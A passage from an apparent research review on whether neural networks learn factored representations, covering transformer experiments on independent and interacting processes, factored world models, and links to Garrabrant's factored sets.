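**Sparsity.** In the example with time, the next value of each x depends only on its present value and new noise. The next values of u₁ and u₂ are 0.5u₁ + 0.4u₂ and 0.4u₁ + 0.5u₂, each plus noise. The true factors therefore need two links between time steps, while the rotated factors need four. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues proved in 2022 that preferring few links can identify the true factors if the true pattern of links is sparse and varied enough.

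These results recover the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling or relabelling of each one. That is enough for factored sets, because relabelling a factor's values leaves its partition unchanged. But the results depend on assumptions that an analyst usually can't confirm from the same data.

### Do transformers represent independent processes separately?

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can find independent factors that nobody has labelled. They ran five small random processes in parallel. At each step, three processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations had its own token. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these tokens alone to predict the next one.

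To predict well, the network has to track the probabilities of each process's hidden states given the past. This takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total, whereas representing all the joint states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Tracking the processes separately loses no information because they are independent, so the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations. The prediction was 10 if the network tracked the five processes separately and 135 if it tracked them jointly. Larger networks also tended to track the processes separately, even though they had ample room for joint tracking. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Their dimensions added up to 14, but together they spanned 12.

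The factors already appeared in the layer that turns each token into a list of numbers. The main directions in this layer grouped the 432 tokens by the symbol of a single process, and those groupings are the factors. By the counting formula, the token set has about 3 × 10⁹⁴⁶ factorisations of this type. Gradient training found the right one without enumerating them, so the number of factorisations does not by itself prevent finding the right one. The result does not give a general algorithm, because Shai and colleagues built their data from independent processes and used their knowledge of those processes to find the corresponding subspaces.

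A second experiment suggests caution about reading factors off a network, because a network can contain separate factors even when the data do not factor exactly. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still moved to a representation with about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded it only later. With 20% of the tokens randomised, they stayed close to the factored form.

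In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work to interacting processes. They connected two small automata so that each received the other's output, and trained transformers on the combined sequence. Linear readouts of the activations recovered the probabilities for each automaton's state almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

They then replaced the part of the activations that represented one automaton with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The new predictions closed about 98% of the gap to the correct predictions for this combination. This operation closely resembles the splice in the definition of history. It provides a direct way to test a proposed factor in a trained network, although it did not work well for some other processes.

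Separate tracking saves more dimensions as the number of automata grows. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks on groups of two to five automata that pass messages around a ring. With five automata, the joint probabilities vary in 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, and the separate probabilities vary in 5 × 8 = 40. The variation is uneven, so fewer dimensions account for 95% of it. Joint tracking would need 124, about eleven times as many as separate tracking. With three or more automata, the networks' dimension count stayed within one of the number predicted for separate tracking.

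The saving can disappear when part of the system is hidden. In another pair of automata, the probabilities fitted into 8 dimensions when the observer saw both outputs, but needed about 22 when one output was hidden. The trained networks needed an average of 27 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance with one output hidden, compared with 16 when both were visible. World models usually observe only part of their environment, so their internal state may not separate cleanly into factors even if the environment does.

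Finding separate parts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint sequence of two variables can be modelled as the output of two automata in feedback, whether or not two separate systems produced it. They note that a process may have several factored representations and that nobody knows which one a transformer tends to learn. They tested small networks on artificial data whose factors were already known, and they describe finding factors that aren't known in advance as the pivotal next step.

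### Factored states in world models

Jha and colleagues tried a factored state in a larger world model with 350 million parameters. They re-encoded its 4,096 numbers per frame into four equal groups, according to whether the content responds to the agent's actions and whether it matters for reward. Only the two action-related groups receive the action as input, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-related groups. They then continued training the model on the new representation and used the model to plan.

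They tested it on 20 tasks, with 20 episodes each, and scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1.

| Tasks | Original model | Factored model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain on familiar tasks. A control model with the same amount of further training but no factored groups scored 0.167, although Jha and colleagues ran it on only half the episodes. On the altered tasks, the factored model did better in all three cases with a new background or object and worse in all three with a new maze layout. Jha and colleagues did no significance tests, and the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

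They also altered two scenes by changing only the background. In the factored representation, 79% and 74% of the resulting change fell into the groups not meant for reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original representation. The groups therefore separate some irrelevant content, but Jha and colleagues did not test whether the groups are independent. Each group encodes the whole frame, and nothing in training discourages the groups from sharing information, so they may not be factors in Garrabrant's sense.

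An earlier method, IFactor (2023), gives a partial guarantee for the same four categories. Jha and colleagues report that it can identify them "in blocks", meaning that it separates the categories from each other but does not identify the individual variables within each one. For factored sets, each block could serve as one large factor. An analyst could then compare variables that depend on different blocks, but could not order variables that depend on the same block.

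Models that divide the state by object can achieve larger gains. Causal-JEPA (Jha et al., 2026) represents each object separately and learns to predict hidden objects from the others. On a task of pushing a block into place, hiding whole objects during training raised the success rate from 60.67% to 88.67%. The comparison model also represented objects separately, so the gain came from the training method.

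None of these experiments used Garrabrant's definitions to compute histories or an order in time. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that they were interested in applying their ideas to understanding neural networks, but they did not develop that application there.
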